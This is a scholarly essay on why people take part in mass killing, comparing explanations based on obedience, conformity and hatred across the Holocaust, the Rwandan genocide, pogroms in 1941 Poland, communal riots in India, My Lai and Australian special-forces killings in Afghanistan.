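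His most striking case is a death march of women prisoners from a camp at Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. The guards still killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women over three weeks. They killed none of the about 600 non-Jewish women who had set out on the same march.

Obedience cannot explain the killings on that march, because the guards were violating an order. Conformity might explain why individual guards joined in, but not why they killed only Jews. Browning's account poorly explains the cruelty and choice of victims that Goldhagen documents.

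The claim that the killing required hatred is much less secure, and one of Goldhagen's own examples counts against it. He notes that German medical staff did not torture the patients they murdered in the "euthanasia" programme, and concludes that the killers' view of their victims determined how they behaved. But the example also means that Germans could murder large numbers of helpless people without the hatred he describes.

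Browning offered several similar cases in reply. In January 1943 men from Battalion 101 were on their way to the cinema when they heard that a Pole had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, where almost everyone except the elderly had fled, and shot all twelve to fifteen people they found, most of them old women. They learned during the operation that the policeman was only wounded, and afterwards they went on to the cinema. German soldiers also massacred Italian prisoners in 1943, days after Italy stopped being their ally.

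Goldhagen's generalization from the killers to the whole nation is even weaker. The killers' behavior is evidence only of what other Germans would have done in the same circumstances, and most Germans were not in a police unit in Poland with their comrades watching.

### Why the interrogations fit both accounts

Browning predicted a dispute like this in 1990. He said that historians reading the same interrogations would agree on only a bare minimum of facts, because which testimony seemed important would depend on the questions they asked.

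The interrogations are also unreliable, and Browning and Goldhagen correct for this differently. The sociologist Michael Mann (2012), in *Nazis, II*, warns that postwar testimony is biased towards fear, discipline and bureaucratic routine, because defendants were desperate to deny being Nazis or antisemites. Goldhagen distrusts statements that make the speaker look better, while Browning accepts some of them. A historian who discards every claim of reluctance will be left with willing killers, whether or not they were typical, and one who believes too many will find reluctant men who conformed.

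The accounts of nausea and breakdown at Józefów are probably not all invented. Many concern Trapp or a named comrade, so the witness gained little by telling them. But a man who was sick after shooting someone did not necessarily think the shooting was wrong, and Goldhagen can accept these accounts and attribute the nausea to squeamishness about blood.

Survivors had less reason to distort events. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. The policemen were middle-aged reservists like those of Battalion 101, and they too killed Jews repeatedly. Rufeisen said that three of the thirteen always stayed away from the anti-Jewish operations and that nobody bothered them. That proportion, 23%, is close to Browning's estimate for the battalion. The second-in-command was a sadist, but Rufeisen had the impression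 that the men saw fighting partisans as proper military work, regarded killing Jews as dirty, and preferred not to discuss it.

Fourteen members of the battalion came from Luxembourg, which Germany had annexed in 1940. They provide a rough test of Goldhagen's explanation because they had not grown up in the culture he blames. A German witness said that the Luxembourgers took part in every action of their company. Two of them published memoirs in 1986 that described sabotage and desertion but never mentioned Jews. Browning takes this silence as strong evidence that they had killed, because men so keen to record their resistance would have mentioned refusing to shoot.

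He had been more cautious about interpreting silence in *One Day in Jozefow*. The German policemen hardly ever mentioned antisemitism, and he concluded that this left the question open. The two judgements are consistent, since people have reason to mention a refusal and to hide antisemitism. The larger problems are that one witness is thin evidence for a claim about fourteen men, and that the men, unlike most of the Germans beside them, were in their early twenties and had served in an army.

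Later research has moved towards explaining the killings by both belief and situation, as the historian Tomasz Frydel summarises in an article on the Polish police under German occupation. Edward Westermann, who studied Police Battalion 310 in Russia, argues that police training and culture turned its members into "ideological soldiers". Ian Rich found in two other battalions that the rank and file resembled ordinary citizens, but that a vanguard of young, more committed officers had disproportionate influence. Studies of Ukrainian and Belorussian auxiliaries mostly describe a minority of ideological killers and a majority who conformed.

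Browning has changed his position too. In a 2000 book and an afterword to the 2017 edition of *Ordinary Men*, he gives more weight to a minority of "ideologically motivated men" who were not simply products of the situation and formed a "crucial nucleus" in the killing. He concedes a good deal to his critics about the core of such units but does not accept Goldhagen's view of the majority.

### Three company commanders

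In October 1941, three German army officers received the same order, so their responses can be compared. Battalion 101 doesn't allow this comparison because one commander made the decision for everyone. The three officers led companies in the 1st Battalion of the 691st Infantry Regiment, which was guarding the area around Krugloye in German-occupied Belarus. The historian Waitman Beorn researched the case, and the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum turned it into teaching material for officers.

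Two weeks earlier, the general in charge of the region had held a conference at Mogilev on fighting partisans, where the head of an SS killing unit spoke about the "Jewish question" and its connection with the partisan movement. The participants then watched a practice search of a village. The search party found no identifiable partisans and shot 32 Jews instead. By linking Jews with partisans, the organisers enabled officers to treat a massacre as a military task.

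On about 7 October the battalion's commander, Major Alfred Commichau, ordered his companies to kill all the Jews in their areas. Hermann Kuhls, 33, who led one company, belonged to the Nazi Party and the SS, and his soldiers knew him as an outspoken antisemite. He began shooting immediately. Josef Sibille, 47, who led another, was also a party member and had fought in the First World War. After a sleepless night he told Commichau that his company would not shoot any Jews unless it caught them with partisans. Commichau asked when Sibille would finally be hard, and Sibille answered that in this case he never would be.

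Friedrich Nöll, whom some of his soldiers thought weak, ignored the order until it came in writing. He then asked for volunteers, but nobody came forward. His first sergeant, Emil Zimber, assigned the shooting to a platoon that had just returned from a night operation. The men were indignant when he read them the order, but he told them "orders are orders", and they shot 114 people at the village of Krucha.

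That sequence is hard to reconcile with Goldhagen's picture of men who wanted to kill. No one in the company volunteered, but it formed a firing squad as soon as someone gave a direct order. Afterwards the soldiers were shocked and said little. According to the company clerk, most had disliked the order, though some thought it was necessary, if brutal, because of the partisans.

Beliefs seem to have mattered more among the officers. The committed antisemite obeyed at once, and Sibille's family suggested that religious conviction was part of his reason for refusing. Party membership alone does not explain the difference, since Kuhls and Sibille were both members. Three men are too few to support a general rule. The officers' effect on their soldiers is clearer. Whether a private in this battalion served in a firing squad that October depended on his company, and perhaps very little on what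 he thought about Jews.

### Who the perpetrators were

Case studies of single units cannot show what sort of people became perpetrators overall, so Mann assembled biographies of 1,581 men and women involved in Nazi genocide. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* reports that he places them towards the "real Nazi" end of the spectrum. The women, the Germans from the Sudetenland in Czechoslovakia, and the ethnic Germans recruited after the army occupied their countries looked fairly ordinary. Among the remaining 90% or so of the sample, roughly two-thirds were long-standing Nazis, and a third had a record of violence or extremism before the war.

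Ethnic Germans from territories that Germany had lost after the First World War, such as Alsace-Lorraine, were over-represented, as were people from regions next to the lost or occupied areas. Many of the ethnic Germans had gone to Germany as refugees. Times Higher Education's *Bitter ideology united killers* (2001) adds that the sample had many teachers, doctors, lawyers and policemen but few people from industry or farming, and relatively more Catholics than Protestants. Most came from places where few Jews lived. Mann takes this as a sign that part of the motive was bitterness about Germany's defeat and losses, in addition to any local antisemitism.

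These results count against Browning if "ordinary" means politically average. They also count against Goldhagen, because if nearly all Germans had been equally ready to kill, we would not expect some regions and professions to be so overrepresented among the killers.

However, Mann's sample has its own bias, because he studied people whom the authorities had identified as presumed war criminals, and investigators tend to concentrate on officers and notorious killers. It covers less than 2% of the more than 100,000 Germans who Goldhagen estimates took part in the murder of the Jews. It includes few men from backgrounds like those of the dockers and drivers of Battalion 101, either because such men killed less often or because prosecutors pursued them less often.

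Mann also studied Battalion 101 and found that 38% of its policemen belonged to the Nazi Party, about twice the share among German men. Browning's figure of 25% covers only the rank and file. Adding the non-commissioned officers, 22 of 32 of whom were party members, would close part of the gap. Courts convicted 13 men from the battalion, 10 of whom belonged to the party. Party members may have done more of the killing, or they may have held the ranks that prosecutors cared about.

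Times Higher Education quotes Mann as saying that the vast majority of perpetrators "never dreamt" of killing in large numbers, and that escalating violence and then war made them used to it. He thinks the committed core drew in more ordinary men through rank and comradeship. Browning reached a similar conclusion, and The New York Review of Books describes research since 2000 as confirming and expanding the earlier findings.

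If this is right, the core needed the ordinary majority and got its cooperation by using vodka, auxiliaries and exemptions for those who could not cope.

### What disgust did

Passion, in the sense of fear or rage, explains little about the killings at Józefów and Krucha, since neither group was reacting to an attack. Hatred may have mattered more. Goldhagen quotes a former police official from the Kraków region who said that his colleagues, with few exceptions, were happy to shoot Jews and "had a ball". Lieutenant Gnade of Battalion 101, who had once hurried his men away from Minsk to avoid a massacre, later learned to enjoy killing.

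Evidence that men drank is not enough to tell whether they enjoyed the shootings or were trying to bear them. At Łomazy, Gnade and an SS officer drank heavily during the shooting, which looks like celebration. But a policeman who did not drink testified that most of the others drank because of the shootings, since such a life was "quite intolerable sober".

At first, disgust was by far the most common reaction, but it rarely led to protest. At Krucha, a soldier named Wilhelm Magel and a sergeant with a doctorate in theology discussed on the way to the forest how to avoid the shooting. Zimber agreed to release them when the next pair arrived, but in the meantime he ordered them to fire. Magel closed his eyes, and the sergeant apparently did the same, because the person in front of them was still standing, unhurt. Zimber then told a local policeman to do the shooting, and the two men went back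 to guard duty. Another sergeant got himself excused by saying that this was not his kind of thing and that enough others would do it voluntarily.

Such men avoided shooting, or tried to, without questioning whether the killing should happen. In a talk reported by Illinois State University, Browning said that the non-shooters in Battalion 101 accepted being seen as weak because it let them avoid shooting without criticising the regime or their comrades. He also found much self-pity among the former policemen and little remorse for the victims.

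The organisers could deal with the men's disgust by replacing a man who was vomiting, handing the shooting to auxiliaries, or deporting the victims by train. An officer who objected on principle was harder to deal with, and in Battalion 101 Buchmann came closest to being one. He told Trapp that he would take no further part in actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to, and Trapp protected him. But shortly before his transfer home in November 1942, when Trapp was absent and the Security Police in Łuków gave the orders, Buchmann led his men to the killing site too.

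## How organisers use fear and hatred

Major Trapp already had his orders when he reminded his policemen at Józefów of the bombs falling on Germany. Any anger he stirred up could have made them more willing to carry out the massacre, but did not cause it.

People may kill out of fear or hatred when they would otherwise have left their victims alone. Someone who has already decided on a killing may also stir up fear or hatred to recruit enough people to carry it out. The killers may feel the same in both cases. Replacing them with machines might prevent the killing in the first case, but in the second it would only save the organiser the work of recruiting.

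### Rwanda in 1994

Organisers in Rwanda recruited on a far larger scale than Trapp. Between 6 April and 19 July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people in a campaign to destroy the Tutsi minority. Specialists on the region argued that the state had organised the killing, with assassination lists, trained militias and extremist broadcasts, while early commentators had described an outburst of old ethnic hatred in a collapsing state. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (2004), the political scientist Scott Straus points out that state organisation does not explain how the leaders got so many civilians to join in.

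The campaign reached people's homes roughly as follows:

1. On 6 April, attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana. His government had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mostly Tutsi rebel army that invaded in 1990. Three days later, Hutu extremists took control of the government.
2. The extremists now controlled a strict hierarchy of 11 prefectures, 145 communes, about 1,500 sectors and about 6,300 cellules, the smallest unit. Instructions from the capital could reach every neighbourhood.
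3. Soldiers and militiamen with guns and grenades attacked Tutsi who had gathered in churches, schools and government buildings. Most of the large massacres happened there.
4. Groups of local men stood at roadblocks and searched houses, fields and marshes for Tutsi in hiding. The state also ordered civilians to join night patrols, and some of the patrols killed.

Orders from above do not explain all of the violence in Rwanda. The political scientist Omar McDoom told LSE that killing had begun in some areas before the extremists took over, and even where local officials opposed it, which he takes as a sign of popular pressure. But according to a review of his book in E-International Relations, he also argues that the killing became nationwide only after the extremists controlled the central government. Nyseth Brehm, in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, compared 142 communes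 and likewise found that the state orchestrated the violence, while local conditions affected how much of it each commune saw. Local anger and fear may have been enough to start some massacres in the first few days, but the evidence suggests that these would not have become a genocide without the state.

### What the killers told Straus

Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 Rwandan prisons in 2002. Rwanda was holding more than 100,000 people on genocide charges. He chose from the few thousand who had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, because they had less reason to lie than prisoners awaiting trial. He selected names at random where he could, so that officials couldn't choose for him. The sample leaves out the main organisers and the soldiers who were on active duty, and it probably includes few of the most committed killers, many of whom had died or fled to Congo.

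Only one of the 210 said that he had attacked alone. On average, a group contained 22 people from any one cellule, and Straus thinks that genocide occurred in 5,852 cellules, which gives:

22 × 5,852 = 128,744 perpetrators

He raised this figure to account for daily changes in the groups' membership, added about 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, and subtracted some for areas with few attacks. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, a later study of court records, reached a similar figure of about 230,000 people guilty of violence. It also estimated that more than 600,000 others were guilty only of property crimes, which suggests that many people saw the genocide mainly as a chance to steal.

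Most of the perpetrators may have killed nobody. Straus's prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 victims each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they killed about 126,000 people, or a quarter of 500,000 victims. The remaining 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots would have killed about 19 people each. Prisoners have a reason to understate how many people they killed, and if they killed twice as many as they admitted, the ordinary participants' share rises to half. Even men who killed nobody could help by surrounding a house or blocking a road.

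In *The Order of Genocide*, Straus concludes that fear and intimidation by other Hutu mainly drove the killing. The war with the RPF made people afraid, and ethnic categories let them treat every Tutsi as part of the enemy, but he does not find that widespread ethnic hatred started the killing. He told UW–Madison News that people who had been violent wanted others to do the same, and that "a kind of group conformity swept through".

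Fear of the rebels fits the passion account, because it could make a man want to attack Tutsi. Fear of other Hutu is closer to obedience, because a man who felt no hostility could still kill to protect himself. Attackers did kill Hutu who refused to take part, whereas the policemen of Battalion 101 faced no comparable danger for refusing.

These stated motives are weak evidence, however. Straus warned in 2004 that the prisoners he interviewed were more likely to distort their motives than the size of their group. They were held by the government the RPF formed after winning the war, so few would have gained from saying they hated Tutsi. In a later essay on studying perpetrators, Straus (2018) admits that "something ultimately does not add up" and asks how much researchers can know about why people commit atrocities.

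Other interviews have the same problem. For *Understanding Individual Motivations and Desistance* (2024), Caspar spoke to 49 former perpetrators in Rwanda and 51 former members of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Many told her they had simply followed orders, and some also described group pressure, fear for their own lives and hateful propaganda.

Goldhagen, who made a similar argument about German killers, distrusts such explanations altogether. In an extract from his book on the website of PBS's *Worse Than War*, he argues that the first question to ask about any perpetrator is whether he believed the victims deserved to die. He gives the example of an SS man who approved of the shooting but was too squeamish to shoot. But the example also shows that people who approve of killing may be unable to do it, so an organiser whose men share his beliefs may still need something more to get them to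 act.

### Friends and neighbours

Social ties are easier to check than motives, because a researcher can map where people lived and whom they knew. For *Who kills?*, McDoom mapped the homes of 2,557 residents of one Rwandan community. Killers were more likely than other residents to live with or near another killer. In *The Path to Genocide in Rwanda*, he extends the map to 3,246 residents and compares the social networks of 130 Rwandans. He finds that whom people knew affected whether they took part, and that the killers knew more people.

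McDoom explains this pattern by influence: neighbours and relatives persuaded or forced each other to join. Brothers or members of one household may also have shared the same hatreds or grievances, so the maps cannot rule out prior beliefs. But hatred does not obviously explain why killers had larger networks. Influence might, because a man who knows more people has more acquaintances who might come to his door and tell him to join a group.

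In *Killing Neighbors*, the political scientist Lee Ann Fujii draws on interviews in prisons and two rural communities to argue that ethnic hatred and fear do not satisfactorily explain why people took part in the Rwandan genocide. According to Scoop's *Rwanda*, a report of a talk she gave in 2005, the people she called "joiners" were often friends of the victims. One man, whom she named Olivier, considered himself a member of a killing group but helped a Tutsi boy escape from it. Another told her that it was impossible to save anyone while in the group.

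Olivier's behaviour is hard to explain if hatred of Tutsi made him kill, because the hatred should not have disappeared when his companions were gone. Killers may also prefer to remember the person they saved. But if such cases were common, much of the emotion that mattered arose inside the group after it formed, and an organiser needed only to bring its members together.

### How much hate radio mattered

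Many writers blame the radio station RTLM, which allies of Hutu hardliners set up in 1993, for turning ordinary Rwandans into killers. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, compared radio there to "the voice of God". If RTLM had this effect, it created the emotion that drew people into the killing, or gave them orders that they obeyed.

Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, tested whether the radio station RTLM set off the killing in Rwanda by comparing where it could be heard with when the violence began. Fewer than one Rwandan in ten owned a radio, although people could listen together, and a technician testified that the station's two transmitters reached only the area around the capital and part of the west. Nobody knows the exact range, so Straus tried four estimates. None clearly matched the order in which the killing began across the country.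 The mountainous prefectures, where FM reception should have been worst, were among the first to see killing. The international court that convicted two RTLM journalists listed only about ten cases of attacks on people or places that the station had named.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott found a larger effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). Using data on individual villages, he estimated that the broadcasts drew about 51,000 people into the killing and accounted for roughly 10% of the violence. The station also affected villages that could not hear it, because militia violence spread from places that could. For militia violence, this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

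His two figures imply a total of about 510,000 perpetrators, more than twice Straus's estimate, so the two men are probably counting different things. Even so, 51,000 is a very large number of people for one station to recruit. The estimate's main weakness is that it measures whether a village could receive the station, not whether people there listened to it.

Both findings imply that something other than RTLM accounted for most of the recruitment. The study compares villages with better and worse reception, so it cannot measure the effect of anything all Rwandans shared, such as fear of the war or the hostility politicians had encouraged for years before 1994. Straus limits his claim to the period of the genocide. Long-standing hatred could therefore have mattered more than either result suggests.

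In the 2012 version of his paper, Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that broadcasts can help people coordinate as well as persuade them. Someone who hears a public call to kill learns that his neighbours have heard it too, and may join because he expects them to. A broadcast can do this even if it changes nobody's feelings about Tutsi, so the station's most important effect may not have been emotional.

### The pogroms of summer 1941

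The Soviet Union had occupied eastern Poland for almost two years when Germany invaded in June 1941 and Soviet authority collapsed. German forces urged local people across the region to attack Jews, in what the Germans called "self-cleansing operations", but only some towns responded. At Jedwabne, according to the historian Jan Gross, Poles rather than Germans were mainly responsible for the massacre of the town's Jews.

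The political scientists Kopstein and Wittenberg asked how typical Jedwabne was in *Intimate Violence* (2018). They counted pogroms in which local people did most of the violence and found that fewer than one community in ten had one. In *Neighborly Violence, Social Science, and Superficial Similarities* (2025), they give the figures as 219 pogroms among more than 2,000 communities.

Survivors and historians usually attribute the pogroms to antisemitism, greed and revenge for supposed Jewish help to the Soviets. Kopstein and Wittenberg do not deny these motives, but argue that they cannot explain why one town had a pogrom and a similar town did not. Some places with the strongest support for antisemitic parties saw little violence, and many of the towns that had suffered most under Soviet rule had no pogrom.

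A better predictor was how people had voted in the 1920s. Pogroms were more likely in places with a large Jewish community and strong support for parties sympathetic to Zionism. In Poland, Zionism included a demand for Jewish national rights, such as control over education. Kopstein and Wittenberg think that Polish and Ukrainian nationalists saw the Jews in these places as political rivals, and attacked to keep them subordinate once they could do so unpunished.

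One objection is that hardly any source from the time mentions political rivalry. Kopstein and Wittenberg reply, reasonably, that people caught up in violence do not talk about voting patterns or population shares. But their explanation then rests on a correlation across towns, which cannot show what any attacker was thinking.

Historians have also questioned whether the violence was local. Kai Struve points to seven towns, including Tarnopol and Złoczów, where he thinks German involvement outweighed everything else. Seven cases out of 219 would change little. John-Paul Himka's objection is more serious. He argues that Ukrainian nationalist militias, often from outside the town, did much of the killing in the Ukrainian areas. If so, the votes may partly predict where militias chose to go rather than where residents attacked their neighbours.

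Hatred was probably necessary for the pogroms, as Kopstein and Wittenberg accept, but it was much more common than the violence. German encouragement was common too. A pogrom seems to have needed both, plus a local conflict that made Jews look like a threat, so the organisers could not produce one wherever they wanted. The Germans still murdered most of the Jews in the towns without pogroms over the next two years, using their own units and auxiliaries.

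### Riots in India

Riots between Hindus and Muslims in India seem to begin with emotion, but the political scientist Steven Wilkinson found that whether they continue depends largely on the state government, which controls the police. He makes this argument in *Communal Riots in India* (2005), using a record of riots from 1950 to 1995 that he built with Ashutosh Varshney.

When several parties compete closely for power in a state, Muslim voters can decide who wins, so any party that hopes for their support has a reason to order the police to stop attacks on Muslims. A government that does not need Muslim votes has less reason to act. Across 14 large states, those where the vote was split among more parties had fewer riots.

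Wilkinson also argues that local politicians may want riots. A riot makes religion more important to voters, which helps a party that hopes to unite Hindus against Muslims. The 2002 violence in Gujarat, in which rioters killed at least a thousand Muslims, fits this argument. Killing was most likely where the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) faced the closest competition, and the party's vote rose most in the districts with the worst violence. Police chiefs in those districts were also more likely to be promoted.

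States with more competitive politics differ in many other ways, so Wilkinson's comparison cannot prove that elections were the cause. *Ethnic conflict* (Bhalotra, Clots-Figueras and Iyer, 2023) provides stronger evidence by comparing places where Muslim candidates narrowly won elections with places where they narrowly lost. Luck partly decides very close elections, so these places should otherwise be similar. Violence fell sharply where a Muslim candidate won, mainly in richer states and in those with more police.

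Other data fit Wilkinson's theory less well. A policy brief by Bhalotra (2013) extends the record to 2010 and finds that violence declined after 1995, as politics became more competitive. But the riots stayed concentrated in the same states, which suggests that slow-changing factors such as population make-up also matter.

If Wilkinson is right, anger in the street may well start a riot, but the government still decides how many people die. A party can also provoke that anger to recruit voters. The record of riots alone often cannot show whether this happened, because a crowd that politicians have provoked looks much like one that formed by itself.

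### Telling an origin from a recruitment tool

If mass killing originates in emotion, we would expect it to begin before anyone orders it and to continue when the authorities try to stop it. In some parts of Rwanda, the earliest massacres did begin before anyone ordered them. But in India, governments that had a reason to stop riots usually could.

If organisers use emotion to recruit people, the killing should depend on the organisers, and more propaganda should bring in more people. The effect of the radio station RTLM and the spread of the genocide after the extremists took over both fit this prediction. But about 90% of the violence would have happened without the station, which limits how much propaganda can explain.

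When people lack fear or hatred, organisers can use threats, loot or group pressure to recruit them, or bring in outsiders. In Rwanda, attackers killed Hutu who refused to take part, and looting attracted hundreds of thousands of people. When most towns in eastern Poland had no pogrom, the Germans used other killers. Fear and hatred made killers easier to find in both places, but the organisers did not depend on them alone.

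This evidence compares villages, towns and states, so we can learn little from it about what the leaders felt. If Rwanda's extremists hated and feared Tutsi as much as anyone they recruited, emotion was both the origin of the genocide and a means of recruiting people for it.

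## Killings that commanders invited or tolerated

The extremists who took over Rwanda in April 1994 wanted the Tutsi dead and organised the killing openly. In many other massacres, soldiers killed for hours without losing control, yet investigators could not prove that anyone had told them to kill civilians. Often their superiors had hinted at it, ignored it, or let earlier killings go unpunished. Such tacit permission is hard to study because hints leave little evidence.

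My Lai is the best-documented case. Browning calls it battlefield frenzy, while Kelman and Hamilton call it a sanctioned massacre. The US Army's own inquiry, led by Lieutenant General William Peers, collected enough testimony to trace what each platoon did that morning. Famous Trials' *The Son My Village Incident* reproduces his summary.

### What Charlie Company was told

Charlie Company belonged to Task Force Barker, a temporary unit about the size of a battalion. Its target was a Viet Cong battalion that the Americans thought was based in Son My, the village that included My Lai. Two earlier operations in the area had failed to bring that battalion to battle. On 15 March 1968 the instructions for a third attempt passed down the chain of command:

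1. Colonel Oran Henderson, the new brigade commander, urged the officers to press forward aggressively and eliminate the battalion.
2. The task force commander, Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, and his staff told the company commanders that most people in Son My were Viet Cong or sympathisers, and that most civilians would have left for market by seven in the morning. Barker ordered Medina to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the food. He gave no instructions for protecting civilians who were still there.
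3. Medina briefed his men. Peers concluded that he embellished Barker's orders, added "a revenge element", and gave the men to understand that only the enemy would be in My Lai and that they were to destroy the enemy.

What Medina said is the most disputed part of the story. According to The Nation, Sergeant Charles West, a squad leader, testified that Medina described the inhabitants as North Vietnamese soldiers, Viet Cong and Viet Cong families, and that "the order was to destroy Mylai and everything in it". Medina denied ordering his men to kill women and children, and a court-martial acquitted him in 1971.

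Both versions could be close to the truth. If Medina told his men to destroy the enemy and that everyone in the hamlet was the enemy, he had no need to mention women and children. West's reference to "VC families" is more damaging, because it suggests that the men expected to find the guerrillas' relatives there and counted them as targets.

### The morning of 16 March

Artillery fire began at about 7.25, and the whole company was on the ground by 7.50. It met no resistance that day. Its only reported casualty was a man, presumably Herbert Carter, who was wounded when his own weapon went off.

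The three platoons behaved differently. The 1st Platoon, under Calley, killed people as it moved through the southern half of the hamlet and rounded up most of the rest into two groups. Its men took one group of 70 to 80 people to a ditch and later shot them there, and shot the other group of 20 to 50 on a trail. The 2nd Platoon killed at least 60 to 70 people in the northern half and in a smaller settlement nearby, and committed several rapes. The 3rd Platoon followed, burning houses and killing livestock, and shot a group of 7 to 12 women and children.

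According to considerable testimony, officers ordered the men to stop two or three times. The 2nd Platoon received such an order at about 9.20 and promptly stopped. The 1st Platoon continued until perhaps 10.30, when the order came again. By these times, the killing lasted a little over two and a half hours, rather than the four hours given in some accounts.

A second, much less well-known massacre took place that morning to the east, where Bravo Company, from a different battalion, had landed as part of the same operation. One of its platoons crossed a bridge and fired a machine gun and rifles into the settlement of My Khe for about five minutes. Its leading men then went in, shooting into houses and throwing explosives into shelters. Peers believed only ten men took part and that they may have killed as many as 90 people. He could not reconstruct the events with certainty, because two of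 the ten were dead and the others refused to testify or claimed to remember nothing.

### The count and the cover-up

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot flying low over My Lai, saw Charlie Company killing the inhabitants. He landed several times to help them and try to stop the killing. Shortly before noon he reported the killings to his company commander, Major Frederic Watke, and other aircrew confirmed his account. People who heard the complaints remembered the word "murder" and estimates of more than a hundred dead.

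Watke took the report to Barker, who later told him he could find nothing to support it. Watke was convinced Barker was lying, but did nothing more until ten that night. The officers who passed the complaint up to the division's commander, Major General Samuel Koster, softened it before it reached him. Meanwhile, Henderson had ordered a company back to My Lai to count the dead and find out how they had died, but Koster had cancelled the order.

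Henderson then investigated by interviewing Thompson and questioning some of Charlie Company's men. Two days after the massacre, he complimented the men on their performance and asked them as a group whether they had witnessed any atrocities. They said no. Peers called the investigation "little more than a pretense". The table shows how much the resulting figures differ from later ones.

| Source of the figure | Civilians killed | Area covered |
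|---|---|---|
| Henderson, flying overhead at about 9.30 | 6 to 8 | My Lai |
| Medina, to Koster that afternoon | 20 to 28 | My Lai |
| Henderson's written report, 24 April 1968 | 20, all by accident | The whole operation |
| Peers, from American testimony alone | At least 175 to 200 | My Lai |
| Peers | Up to 90 | My Khe |
| Army criminal investigators and other evidence | Possibly more than 400 | All of Son My |
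| Vietnamese district chief, April 1968 | More than 400, plus 90 | The two hamlets that included My Lai and My Khe |
| Viet Cong propaganda | 500 | All of Son My |

The officers responsible gave the lowest figures. The Viet Cong's figure was much closer to the truth than Henderson's, though he dismissed it as propaganda. Peers's figure for My Lai is a minimum that counts "men, women, and children" together, and his inquiry could confirm only three or four of the dead as Viet Cong.

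Peers's findings, reproduced on Famous Trials, list 28 officers, from Koster down to platoon leaders and including two chaplains, whom he suspected of offences such as failing to report the killings or suppressing information about them. Many men in both companies had committed no crime, but none of them reported the massacres. The army's rules made reporting harder, because they required soldiers to report war crimes to their commanding officer but did not cover what to do if he was involved. Medina told his men not to discuss the operation, and advised one of them not to write to his congressman.

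Calley was the only soldier a court convicted over the massacre.

### Testing My Lai against the three questions

The men at My Lai wanted revenge, and without that emotion they would probably have killed fewer people, though they might still have killed. But they were not in a fight, and the killing does not look like a forward panic. By Peers's figures, the 1st Platoon captured and guarded roughly half or more of those who died in My Lai before shooting them. The 2nd Platoon also stopped when someone told it to. Peers found no evidence that anyone was under the influence of drugs.

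Peers thought Medina had encouraged the men's desire for revenge in his briefing, much as Trapp had given his policemen a grievance at Józefów.

The massacre probably would not have happened without the order, if "order" includes tacit permission. Peers concluded that it resulted primarily from the nature of the orders issued within the task force. The best evidence is that two companies from different battalions killed civilians on the same morning. The companies shared the intelligence briefing, Barker's instructions, and what Peers called a permissive attitude towards non-combatants in parts of the brigade. Losses might also explain both massacres, since mines or booby traps killed one man and wounded seven in another Bravo platoon that day, but they do not as easily explain the 2nd Platoon's response to the order to stop.

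Peers found that directives at every level of command required soldiers to safeguard civilians and treat prisoners humanely. These directives had little effect on men whose captain had just told them there would be no civilians.

The rapes need a separate explanation, because nothing in the briefings called for them. They were opportunistic violence by men who were already free to do as they liked to the villagers.

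The killings would not have happened without men willing to kill, but they did not take many. At My Khe, ten men apparently killed dozens of people, about nine each if the higher figure is right. At My Lai, Dursi refused to fire and others held back, but the men beside them did the shooting. Thompson did more than refuse, but the killing at the ditch was over before he made his formal complaint. The aircrews' radio messages may have helped bring about the order to stop.

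An autonomous weapon without anger could have removed one cause of the My Lai massacre, but not the false briefing. The soldiers could see that the people in front of them were old men, women and children, so better sensors would have added no information. An obedient machine instructed to treat everyone in the area as an enemy would have had no reason to stop until someone changed its instructions.

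### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

Some Australian soldiers in Afghanistan apparently thought of killing as a routine, which nobody at My Lai seems to have done. In 2016 the head of the Australian Army asked for an inquiry into rumours about special forces, and Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, led it. His team interviewed 423 witnesses and reviewed more than 20,000 documents. The public version of the inquiry's report is the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020).

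Brereton found credible information that special forces soldiers, or people acting at their direction, unlawfully killed prisoners or civilians in 23 incidents. These incidents involved 39 dead and 25 Australian perpetrators, some of them accessories. He found another 28 incidents unsubstantiated after detailed examination, and dropped a further 11. "Credible information" means roughly reasonable grounds for suspicion, which is a lower standard than proof. The inquiry could also compel witnesses to give evidence that a criminal court might not admit.

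In the vast majority of the 23 incidents, the soldiers had already captured the victim, and none of the incidents was a disputable decision in the heat of battle. Every witness understood that killing a prisoner was illegal, so ignorance of the law does not explain the killings.

Some of them were initiations. In a practice known as "blooding", a patrol commander, who was usually a corporal or sergeant, had a junior soldier shoot a prisoner so that he would achieve his first kill. It typically went as follows:

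1. The patrol secured a compound and detained the local men.
2. The patrol commander took one prisoner aside with the junior soldier and told the soldier to kill him.
3. Members of the patrol put a "throwdown" beside the body. This was a pistol, radio, grenade or similar item that they carried with them so that photographs would show an armed enemy.
4. They agreed on a cover story for the official report, and a code of silence protected it.

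Soldiers probably first carried throwdowns to avoid awkward questions when a man they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Once they were carrying them, they could also use them to hide a murder.

Apart from their individual psychology, the patrol commanders appear in Brereton's account to have had three motives: to clear the battlefield of people they believed to be insurgents, to "blood" new soldiers with a first kill, and to beat other patrols' kill counts. Anger is not on the list, though many of these soldiers had seen friends killed or wounded, and some witnesses complained that the authorities kept releasing captured insurgents. Brereton also quotes the view that killing becomes easier each time a soldier pulls the trigger on a living target, which is similar to what Browning found in Battalion 101.

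The junior soldiers' reasons were also familiar. A patrol commander was a "demigod" who could make or break a career. New members had worked very hard to join the Special Air Service Regiment (SASR) and dreaded being known as a "lemon". Afghanistan was so far from home that they could treat what happened there as separate from their ordinary lives.

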